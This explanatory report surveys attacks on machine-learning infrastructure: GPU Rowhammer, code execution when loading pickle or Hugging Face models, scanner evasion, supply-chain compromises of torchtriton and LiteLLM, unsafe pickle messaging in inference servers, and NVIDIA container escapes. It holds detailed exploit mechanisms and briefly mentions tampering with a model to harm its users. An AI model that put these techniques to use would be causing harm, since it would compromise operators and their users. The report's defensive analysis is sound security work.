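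The A100, an older data-centre GPU with HBM, can limit the effect of a detected error to the program that caused it, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other customers' work. But according to Lin and colleagues, its ECC has the same weakness to triple flips. An attacker who could produce such flips on an A100 might still take control, though nobody has shown that this is possible.

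### How NVIDIA and the cloud companies judged the risk

NVIDIA treats Rowhammer as a general problem of memory chips whose risk depends on the chip, the platform and the settings. In its 2025 notice, it indicates that several generations of GPUs may be affected, including the newer Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs. After Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update the notice.

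Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 reward. This is a small sum for an attack that can take over a whole computer, which suggests that Google considered the risk to its services low. The researchers also informed Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, but the paper mentions no assessment from either company.

NVIDIA published new advice on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper appeared. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised it for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now advises customers to combine it with the IOMMU rather than rely on it alone. It also advises them to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance.

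The attack has no CVE number. Updating the driver does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

Monitoring the GPU's count of repaired errors can miss an attack. According to Lin and colleagues, the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it includes triple flips that ECC miscorrects as ordinary repairs. A sudden rise in the count would still be a useful warning, since an attacker usually causes many single flips before finding a triple one.

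A lasting fix would require better defences in the memory, such as counting how often each row is opened and refreshing the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. For existing cards, The Next Web reports that the researchers advise against sharing a GPU between customers who do not trust each other. This protects cloud customers, but a workstation owner who runs an untrusted program is still at risk.

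## Model files and packages that run code when loaded

All the Rowhammer attacks begin with the attacker's program already running on the victim's machine. Developers can start such a program without knowing it, because opening a model file or importing a Python package may run code that a stranger wrote.

### How opening a pickle file can run commands

PyTorch saves models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. According to Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), a pickle file consists of instructions that a small virtual machine inside Python carries out in order. Some instructions supply data, such as a number or a list, while others name a Python class or function and call it. Pickle needs to make these calls because rebuilding an object usually means running the code that creates such objects. To restore a tensor, for example, the instructions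 call PyTorch's function for rebuilding tensors and give it the shape and data.

The file's author can name a function that runs operating-system commands. Python calls that function while loading the file, before the user has seen the model, and with all the user's permissions.

The `weights_only` option in PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, is meant to stop files from running code when loaded. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) explains that the option uses a restricted version of the pickle machine, which accepts only tensors and simple types such as numbers and text, and blocks any other imports listed in the file. The user gets the weights but not the structure of the network, so the code that defines the model has to come from somewhere else. PyTorch now loads only weights by default, according to Unit 42, the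 research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### CVE-2025-32434

In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed in a security advisory that a malicious file could run commands even with `weights_only=True`. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's documentation described this setting as safe. People who knew that pickle was dangerous had turned the setting on for that reason, and doing so may have made them more willing to open files from strangers. The public advisory does not explain how a file could get past the restrictions.

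OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists version 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as vulnerable, and 2.6.0 as the first fixed version. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 under CVSS version 4 and 9.8 under version 3. The same protection failed again in 2026.

### A configuration file that fetched code

Hugging Face's Transformers library can download and assemble a model with one command, `from_pretrained`. Some models come with their own Python code, which the library should run only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to True. The setting is False by default, and many companies' security policies rely on that default.

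Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* (2026) describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw the company disclosed on 4 June 2026 that let a model's author run code even when the setting was False. Every model has a configuration file in JSON, a plain text format, with settings such as the size of the vocabulary. Transformers copied every setting in this file into its internal configuration, including settings that only the library should control. If the setting that selected the attention kernel looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded a package from there and imported it, which ran the package's code. An attacker could therefore publish a normal-looking model whose configuration file named a second repository containing malicious code. Hugging Face's developers had filtered the public version of this setting but overlooked the internal one.

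The vulnerable code was in `transformers` versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and an attack worked only if the user had installed the optional `kernels` package. The CVE Program's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security found that the vulnerable code did not exist before 4.56.0.

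Inspecting the weights would not have revealed this attack, because the malicious code came from another repository and the configuration file contained only a name. In the PyTorch attack, the malicious instructions were in the weight file itself.

The Transformers flaw has a lower severity score, 7.8, but this is weak evidence that it is less dangerous. The PyTorch flaw was scored as a network attack that needs no help from the victim, and the Transformers flaw as a local attack that does need help. Both attacks require the victim to load a model that the attacker made.

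Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. The library now ignores two internal settings in a model's configuration file. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted settings, since a list of forbidden ones works only if developers think of every dangerous setting.

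The public CVE record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned a security vulnerability among several routine repairs. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads.

Pluto Security counts 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during the six months before the fix. The number of exposed machines was probably far smaller, because the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. As of 26 May, the CVE record shows no known exploitation.

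A second flaw in Transformers became public around the same time. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), version 5.2.0 let the configuration of LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, override the user's `trust_remote_code=False` setting.

### Safe formats and the code that comes with a model

Hugging Face's safetensors format removes the problem with pickle because its files contain only the weights and one JSON object that describes them, with no instructions for calling functions.

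But weights can't be used without code that implements the model's design. The Transformers library includes this code for common designs, but a model with a new design often comes with its own Python files. A user who agrees to run these files lets their author run any code on the user's machine, just as a malicious pickle would. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that weights-only formats just move the question of trust from the weights to the code. A safe format also doesn't protect against weights that hide bad behaviour, such as those in the quantization attacks.

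Some formats try to store the whole model as data, without separate code. Keras, a framework that works closely with TensorFlow, describes a model's layers in JSON and has a "safe mode" for loading them. Skops does something similar for scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning. Digregorio and colleagues found six vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, all of which let a model file run code of the attacker's choice.

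The Keras flaws show that using JSON alone doesn't make a model file safe to load. JSON contains only text, but Keras used that text to decide which Python functions to call. In the first flaw, a file could list a function that runs system commands as a layer of the network. Keras was then changed to accept functions only from a short list of modules, mainly its own. The researchers next found functions within Keras that could switch safe mode off and load a second, unprotected model. In the third flaw, Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for files in its older HDF5 format.

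Google's security team declined to treat the third case as a vulnerability and told the researchers that safe mode was not reliable enough to be a security boundary, but the Keras developers fixed the flaw.

The names of such settings affect how people judge the risk. Digregorio and colleagues showed a small sample of 53 practitioners two nearly identical Keras programs and asked how comfortable they would be loading a shared model with each. Their average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the share worried about code execution fell from 83% to 15%.

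ONNX, another format, avoids much of the problem by allowing only a fixed set of mathematical operators. This works well for running a finished model but is much less flexible for training.

### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools and shows users a final label. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones. Six of the malicious files exploited the Keras and Skops flaws, which had been public for several weeks. In the table, a file counts as flagged if the tool reported it as unsafe or suspicious.

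| Scanner | Malicious files flagged (of 7) | Harmless files flagged (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 0 | 0 |
| ClamAV | 0 | 0 |
| Protect AI | 3 | 2 |
| JFrog | 3 | 2 |
| Hugging Face's final label | 4 | 2 |

Of the three malicious files without a warning label, two were labeled "Safe" and the third never got a result because a scanner stayed stuck in its queue. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face had introduced Skops as a secure way to share models.

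Both false alarms came from harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer, which can hold arbitrary Python code. Protect AI's rule flagged models for having such a layer, regardless of what the layer did, yet it missed a layer that opened a command shell.

Picklescan relied on the file's extension. It recognised a malicious pickle when the name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but reported "not a pickle" when the researchers renamed the same file to end in `.skops` or `.keras`.

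Eleven files are too few to estimate a general error rate. Most of the malicious ones used new methods, so scanners probably do better on ordinary malicious pickles with ordinary names. Scanners also produce many alerts. By April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. A rule that flags every Lambda layer makes real attacks harder to find.

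### Loading a model in isolation

Loading models in isolation can limit the damage from a malicious file even if nobody recognises it as malicious. Pluto Security recommends opening models in a container (a restricted environment for running programs) that has no passwords or keys, no outgoing network connection and little access to files. Malicious code would still run there, but there would be little for it to steal and no easy way to send it out.

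Nobody seems to have measured how well this works in practice, and it is limited because a model eventually has to run where users can reach it, often on a server that handles private conversations. An operator can open an untrusted pickle in isolation, save its weights as safetensors and deploy only the new file, which doesn't contain the pickle's instructions. However, those instructions may already have changed the model. Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack called Sleepy Pickle, in which code in the file tampers with the model to harm the people who later use it. Saving the weights in a safe format would preserve any changes to them.

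### The false torchtriton package

Anyone who installs a framework also installs the packages it depends on, and these can run code too. A Python package may run code when it is installed, when a program imports it, or, if it includes a special file, whenever Python starts.

In December 2022, an attacker used a malicious package to reach people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds, the unfinished versions it publishes every day. These builds depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch offered on its own download site. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, so the attacker could upload a package there under the same name. The installation program pip gave PyPI precedence and fetched the attacker's version (PyTorch, 2022). This method, called dependency confusion, did not require the attacker to break into any of PyTorch's systems.

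The false package affected people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December. Stable versions of PyTorch were safe. The malicious program ran only when something imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. It then collected:

- the computer's name, the username, the current folder and environment variables, which often contain passwords
- the system's list of user accounts
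- the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines
- up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, if they were smaller than about 100 kilobytes

The package sent all this out disguised as encrypted DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. PyTorch did not report how many people had downloaded it. According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data, which victims could not check.

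PyTorch replaced the dependency with `pytorch-triton` and registered a harmless package under that name on PyPI so that nobody else could claim it.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application use many companies' models through one interface, so it often holds the keys to all of an organisation's AI accounts. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, neither time through dependency confusion.

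On 24 March, a group known as TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the package's real page on PyPI. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM project ran automatically on its code. The group had already compromised Trivy and used it to obtain the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

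The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets. Version 1.82.8 did so whenever Python started, even if the user never ran LiteLLM. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, a mistake in this startup code made the program keep starting copies of itself until it crashed a machine at the company FutureSearch, whose researchers then found the malware at 11:48 UTC.

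LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but Snyk says about three hours. The discovery came more than an hour after the first upload, which is hard to reconcile with the shorter figure. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the whole program ready to run, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

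LiteLLM then tightened its release process and began signing its Docker images, but the second attack came through that process. In May, the company had accidentally published a file containing a master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that staff removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) counts three stolen tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes how stolen tokens let the attacker both submit and approve the malicious release.

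On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. It stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*) and in the official Docker images for about another hour. Martin cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

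| Malicious package | How it reached users | When its code ran |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Same name on a public site that pip preferred | On import |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8, March 2026 | Stolen publishing credentials | Whenever Python started |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Stolen GitHub tokens and the official release system | Whenever Python started |

Comparing the published package with the public source code could have exposed the March attack, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI without changing the source code. In October, a valid signature did not help, because it correctly showed that LiteLLM's system had built the package.

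Users who pinned LiteLLM to an exact older version were safe both times. Waiting a few days before installing any new release would also have avoided both attacks, since others discovered them within hours. Waiting would have been less reliable against torchtriton, which went unnoticed for five days. It also delays security fixes, and the release notes for Transformers 5.3.0 gave users little reason to install it quickly.

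## An unsafe network pattern copied between inference servers

Some inference servers accepted pickled objects over the network from anyone who could connect, so an attacker could run code on them without getting someone to load a malicious model file. In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, described this flaw in six projects and named it ShadowMQ. Developers had copied code between at least three of them.

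### How a message can run code

A model too large for one machine runs on several, which send each other intermediate results and instructions on what to process next. Many inference servers send these messages with ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library. One program opens a socket, which is a connection point with a network address and port number, and other programs connect to it. ZeroMQ does not check who is connecting unless the developer sets this up.

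ZeroMQ delivers messages as plain bytes, which the receiving program has to convert back into usable data. ZeroMQ's Python library has a convenient function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle. Whoever writes the message can therefore choose what code the server runs, as with a pickled model file. That code has the same permissions as the inference server, which usually include access to the weights and users' prompts.

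Checking a message after unpacking it is too late. LMDeploy, another inference server, checked that each message had the expected type, but VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* points out that it did so only after pickle had unpacked the message.

The address a socket listens on determines which machines can connect to it. If the socket listens on localhost, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it listens on all network interfaces, any machine that can reach the server can connect unless a firewall blocks it.

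### Six projects and their repairs

Oligo found the first case in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on language models. It then found nearly identical code in five other projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

The Hacker News calls the Llama Stack flaw the root cause, but Oligo gives no evidence that anyone copied the code from there. Oligo also does not show where the unsafe code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM or Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve came from. Some developers may have made the mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj` is a ready-made function and, according to Oligo, documentation rarely warns about such risks.

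| Project | CVE | Repair | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle | Fixed in October 2024 |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Signed messages | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | New engine without the flaw | Maintainers chose not to repair the old engine |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | MessagePack instead of pickle | Fixed in 2025 |
| SGLang | None at the time | Incomplete | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |
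| Sarathi-Serve | None | None | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

JSON and MessagePack store only data, such as numbers, text and lists, so unpacking them does not run the sender's code. The developer has to write the code that rebuilds more complicated objects. Max Server was vulnerable only if the operator switched on an experimental cache feature, according to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*.

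NVIDIA added a signature to each message instead. The sender calculates a short code from the message and a secret key:

code = HMAC(key, message)

The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and rejects the message if the codes differ. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but an attacker who takes over a legitimate program may obtain the key and sign malicious messages. In May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) recorded another unsafe deserialization flaw in TensorRT-LLM, in a different component.

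Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but the official record, MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), states that the maintainers "have decided not to fix this issue". The flaw was in an older engine that vLLM had already turned off by default, and fixing it would have required extensive changes. The flaw affected only deployments that used this engine to split a model's calculations across several machines, and the maintainers advised those users to keep the machines on a secure network. vLLM's advisory (2025) gives the same decision but lists version 0.10.0 as patched, perhaps because the developers had removed the old engine by then.

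vLLM had similar flaws elsewhere. Its developers repaired one in version 0.8.0, in the code that connects vLLM to Mooncake, a system for moving cached results between machines. They then had to repair another `recv_pyobj` call in the same code in version 0.8.5, according to vLLM's *Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025).

### More cases in 2026

In March 2026, Orca Security reported two more SGLang components that unpickled messages from unauthenticated connections, and a script that unpickled crash records. SGLang's maintainers had not responded when Orca published its findings. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, later confirmed that version 0.5.10 fixed all three. CERT/CC did not mention the flaw that Oligo reported, so it is unclear whether this version also completed the earlier repair. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) described the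 same mistake in another part of SGLang, with a severity score of 9.1.

The pattern also appeared in LMDeploy, whose developers switched to JSON, and in KTransformers, where OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes a socket open on all network interfaces. LightLLM made the same mistake without ZeroMQ, by accepting pickles over WebSockets, a type of connection that web applications use (Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026)).

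LMCache, which stores intermediate results so that inference servers can reuse them, had the flaw from October 2025 to October 2026. In multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate program that several copies of vLLM can share. A guide from LMCache (2026), published seven months after Oligo's report, describes sending pickled data over ZeroMQ as a normal method when the programs cannot use shared memory.

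The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026, when no fix was available. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), an attacker could run code on the cache server by sending it one message. LMCache's official container images ran the server as root, the account with full administrator rights. The server listened only on localhost by default, but LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on many machines, made it listen on every network interface.

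LMCache has since fixed the flaw. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists the changes in version 0.5.6, which LMCache recommends in its advisory of 16 October. The server now accepts only permitted data types in MessagePack, the examples use localhost, and the containers no longer run as root. The message format has also changed, so operators probably have to update the cache server and its workers together.

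OffSeq does not list any new authentication, so someone who can reach the socket may still be able to send ordinary commands. On 6 October, a GitHub user alleged that outsiders could read other customers' cached data and run commands through other LMCache services. The maintainers had not confirmed these reports by 7 October, when JFrog disclosed the flaw it had found.

### A missing bounds check in llama.cpp

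Replacing pickle does not make every message safe. llama.cpp, a popular inference engine written in C and C++, has an optional server that lets one machine run part of a model on another. On 26 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, a vulnerability that let anyone who could reach this server write outside its allocated memory.

A client can ask the server where a block of memory begins, then tell it to copy data to an address. The server should check that the destination lies within the block, but it skipped this check when the destination tensor had zero elements, presumably because an empty tensor takes up no space. It still copied the data. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) explains that an attacker could choose an address before the start of the block and crash the server or run code.

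The message contained only data, so switching from pickle to JSON would not have helped. The server needed to check that the address was valid, just as an operator needs to check that its writes stay within an array. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the llama.cpp developers released a fix in build b12658, two days before the disclosure.

Three months earlier, Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) had described another missing check in the same server. An earlier fix rejected one kind of invalid tensor but did not check which operation the client requested. GitHub had automatically closed the report of the problem after nobody responded for a while.

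### Reaching Ray through a browser

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs and machine-learning work over many machines. Its flaw, CVE-2025-62593, shows that listening only on localhost does not always keep attackers out. If a developer running Ray on a laptop visits a malicious website, or a site with a malicious advertisement, an attacker can gain access to the laptop.

The attack uses DNS rebinding. The visitor's browser looks up the address of the attacker's website and downloads a script from it. The attacker then changes the website's address to that of the visitor's machine. The browser still treats it as the same website, so the script can send requests to Ray. Ray tried to block browsers by rejecting requests whose User-Agent header began with "Mozilla", but attackers could get past this check if the visitor used Firefox or Safari.

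Ray's developers disclosed the flaw in November 2025 and fixed it in version 2.52.0. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that attackers were exploiting it and gave federal agencies three days to patch it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). The same method probably would not work against the ZeroMQ sockets, because browsers send web requests and ZeroMQ expects a different opening exchange.

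CISA's entries for the Llama Stack, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM flaws listed no known exploitation when those flaws became public. The llama.cpp flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities on the day it was disclosed.

### Why one flaw scored both 6.3 and 9.8

News reports give the Llama Stack flaw two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3, which come from different versions of CVSS. The software security company Snyk scored it 9.3 under version 4.0 and 9.8 under version 3.1, according to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*. The 6.3 also comes from version 3.1, so the two assessments differ by 3.5 points on the same scale. Cyber Florida attributes the lower score to Meta, but the record reproduced by GCVE (2024) shows that CISA added it.

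CVSS 3.1 scores flaws like these by adding a number for the possible damage to a number for how easy the attack is, then rounding up to one decimal place. The table shows how the score changes with the assumptions. All four rows assume a simple attack that needs no help from the victim.

| Assumptions | Damage | Ease of attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low damage, attacker has basic access, any network | 3.37 | 2.84 | 6.3 |
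| High damage, attacker has basic access, any network | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| High damage, attacker needs no access, any network | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| High damage, attacker has basic access, nearby network only | 5.87 | 2.07 | 8.0 |

The first row is CISA's assessment of Llama Stack, the third matches Snyk's score, and the last is the assessment of the vLLM flaw in its official record. Snyk's assumptions seem more accurate than CISA's, because the socket had no authentication and an attacker who can run code may do a lot of damage. CISA's entry also classifies the technical impact as "total", which is hard to reconcile with low damage.

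The severity scores for the TensorRT-LLM flaw also depend on assumptions about access. NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.8, assuming the attacker already had local access to the server. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025043008* (2025) rated it "Low". Oligo attributes a score of 9.3 to the US National Vulnerability Database, but Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) lists NVIDIA's 8.8 and shows the database's entry as "Deferred".

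JFrog's severity score of 9.8 for LMCache applies to a server that other machines can reach, which the default setting prevents. The risk therefore depends on how each data centre configures the software, and a high score does not mean that most installations are vulnerable.

### Does a private network solve the problem?

vLLM's maintainers have a reasonable argument for relying on a private network in their case. The vulnerable machines do not wait for strangers to connect. They connect to the deployment's main machine and unpickle what it sends. An attacker therefore has to take over the main machine first, or redirect traffic on the local network to a machine of their own.

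A private network gives much less protection once an attacker is inside it. Someone who breaks into the main machine can use the flaw to take over all the others. In a shared cluster, even a compromised minor program may be able to reach an open socket. JFrog notes that even when LMCache is behind a firewall, any machine that can still connect to it can run code.

Operators also cannot always keep the traffic private. The Mooncake sockets in vLLM listened on every network interface, and Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* notes that users could not limit them to a trusted network. Elsewhere in vLLM, users could specify a private address, but PyTorch's communication code ignored it and listened on every interface. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM added a workaround.

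Oligo searched for the bytes that ZeroMQ sends at the start of a connection and found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. This is good evidence that operators leave such sockets exposed, but not that thousands of AI servers are vulnerable. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and nobody can tell from the opening bytes whether a program uses pickle. Oligo says some of the sockets clearly belonged to production inference servers, but does not report how many or how it identified them.

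The count also leaves out sockets that an attacker could reach only from inside a company's network. It is therefore a poor estimate of the number of vulnerable servers and could be too high or too low. A better survey would identify the software and version behind each socket and ask operators to check their internal networks.

### Why dependency scanners miss copied code

A dependency scanner lists the packages installed on a machine and compares their names and versions with public advisories. For the first Mooncake flaw, Ecosyste.ms' *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* lists the package `vllm`, from version 0.6.5 up to but not including 0.8.0. It also counts 46 packages that depend on vLLM, which a scanner can find because they declare that dependency.

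A copied file has no package name or version of its own. If a company ran SGLang in November 2025, its scanner would have found no SGLang advisory for the flaw Oligo had reported, and the vLLM advisory would not have matched, even though SGLang contained a file adapted from vLLM. Updating vLLM would not have changed SGLang's copy either. The scanner could flag the flaw only after someone found it in SGLang and published a separate advisory.

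Developers can find exact copies of a file by comparing fingerprints, but this misses copies in which even one character has changed. Searching for the dangerous function, `recv_pyobj`, would find the call in LMDeploy but not the flaw in LMCache, which received MessagePack data and used pickle only for one special type within it. Searching for every use of pickle would find both, along with many harmless uses that someone would have to review.

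Oligo's product instead monitors running programs for ZeroMQ messages that reach pickle. This does not depend on package names, but it detects the pattern only when a program runs that code, so it would miss the pattern in an experimental feature that nobody switches on during testing.

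## GPU drivers, containers and memory isolation

An attacker who takes over an inference server may also be able to reach other customers on the same machine if the machine does not isolate its programs well. A malicious customer may be able to do the same, and can already run code on the machine without exploiting any flaw.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

The operating-system kernel prevents processes, which are running programs, from accessing each other's files and memory. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine, including its own file system and network settings. Containers start quickly and need little extra memory because those on the same machine share one kernel. A bug in that kernel can therefore expose all of them.

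A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A hypervisor, such as KVM in Linux, runs VMs on a physical machine, called the host. An attacker who takes over the operating system inside a VM still has to break out of the VM to reach the host.

Copy Fail, a Linux flaw from 2026, let an ordinary process change the operating-system kernel's cached copies of files and gain administrator rights on almost any Linux system released since 2017. Containers on one machine share that cache. Srnka's *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* explains that the flaw did not affect E2B, a company that sells isolated environments for AI agents, because its sandboxes use a kernel without the faulty feature.

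Containers that share a GPU also share its driver, which runs with full privileges and takes commands from all of them. AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference* describes a bug that let a local user crash the whole machine by asking the driver to clear GPU memory under certain conditions. The driver bugs used in the GPUBreach attack were worse because they gave the attacker administrator rights.

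### How a container gets access to a GPU

A container starts from an image, which is a package of files. The image can include PyTorch and a model, but the container also needs NVIDIA libraries that match the host's driver, and the image's author can't know which driver version the host will have. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the matching libraries and access to the GPU when the container starts.

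The security company Wiz describes the steps for Docker, a popular program for managing containers:

1. Docker writes a description of the new container, and the toolkit adds an instruction, or hook, to it.
2. A lower-level program called runc sets up the container and then runs the hook.
3. The hook makes the GPU and the libraries available inside the container.
4. runc applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the customer's program.

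The third step runs on the host with administrator rights, because ordinary programs are not allowed to attach the host's files and devices to a container. It runs before important restrictions take effect. The hook must also handle files from the image, which may come from an attacker.

### A file that changed after the check

Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, the first of three serious flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia Container Toolkit found to have worrying security flaws*. NVIDIA released a fix later that month.

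To support older software, the toolkit looked for certain NVIDIA libraries in the image and attached them at a second location in the container. It first checked that every path stayed within the container, then attached the files one by one. A malicious image could arrange for the first attachment to change where the next path led. The toolkit did not check the paths again, so it could attach the host's entire file system to the container.

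The attacker could only read the host's files this way, but could still send commands to Docker on the host and have it start a new container with full privileges, which gave them control of the machine. Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, which it doesn't name. In some cases, an attacker could have taken over a cluster of machines that several customers shared. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's stricter alternative to ordinary containers, although the last step sometimes needed changes to work there.

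NVIDIA's first fix, released in September, was incomplete. *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*, from Trend Micro, reports that an attacker could still exploit a gap between check and use in version 1.17.3 with default settings. In version 1.17.4, this worked only if the operator had turned on an option to use libraries from the container. Accounts differ on who found the flaw. Trend Micro says it did so while reviewing the patch, Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team, and The Hacker News (2025) credits Wiz.

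Trend Micro also found that some containers left entries in one of the host's tables after they stopped. The table could grow until Docker could not start new containers and administrators could not log in.

| Flaw | Became public | Severity | Vulnerable toolkit versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 (the incomplete fix) | February 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.3, and 1.17.4 with one option on |
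| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 |

OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) gives the first flaw a score of 8.3, on the assumption that the attack is difficult to carry out.

### Container settings that affected the host

Wiz submitted CVE-2025-23266 to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published *NVIDIAScape* two days later.

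An image's author can define environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. These should affect only programs inside the container, but one of the toolkit's hooks inherited them too. Linux has an environment variable that makes a program load extra code. By setting it in an image, an attacker could make the hook load code from that image and run it on the host with administrator rights. The attacker needed only a three-line build file and the code to load.

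The vulnerability recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* could have let a malicious customer on a shared GPU server read, steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the machine. The record shows that CISA knew of no exploitation as of 18 July 2025.

A firewall does little to stop this attack, because the malicious code arrives in a container image that the operator chooses to run. Wiz advises operators to prioritize patching machines that run images from untrusted sources.

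Some operators attach GPUs through a newer standard, the Container Device Interface (CDI). CDI protected them from the 2024 flaw because it bypassed the faulty code. In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, however, the 2025 flaw affected only operators who used CDI.

### LeftoverLocals

The toolkit flaws let an attacker escape a container. LeftoverLocals, an attack disclosed in January 2024, let one user read another's data on the same GPU without leaving the container.

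A GPU's cores are grouped into compute units, and each unit has a small, fast store called local memory. Kernels copy numbers there that they will need repeatedly. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes each:

84 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 million bytes, or 5.5 MB

When one user's kernel finishes, another user's kernel may run on the same compute units. The affected GPUs did not reliably erase local memory between kernels, so a few lines of code in the second kernel could copy whatever the first had left there.

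Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) attributes such problems partly to GPUs having been designed for graphics, where speed mattered most and leaks seldom had serious consequences. Trail of Bits also knew of no common security standard for handling sensitive data on GPUs. One open-source AMD driver erased local memory, but it used a separate kernel to do this, so an attacker's kernel could run first.

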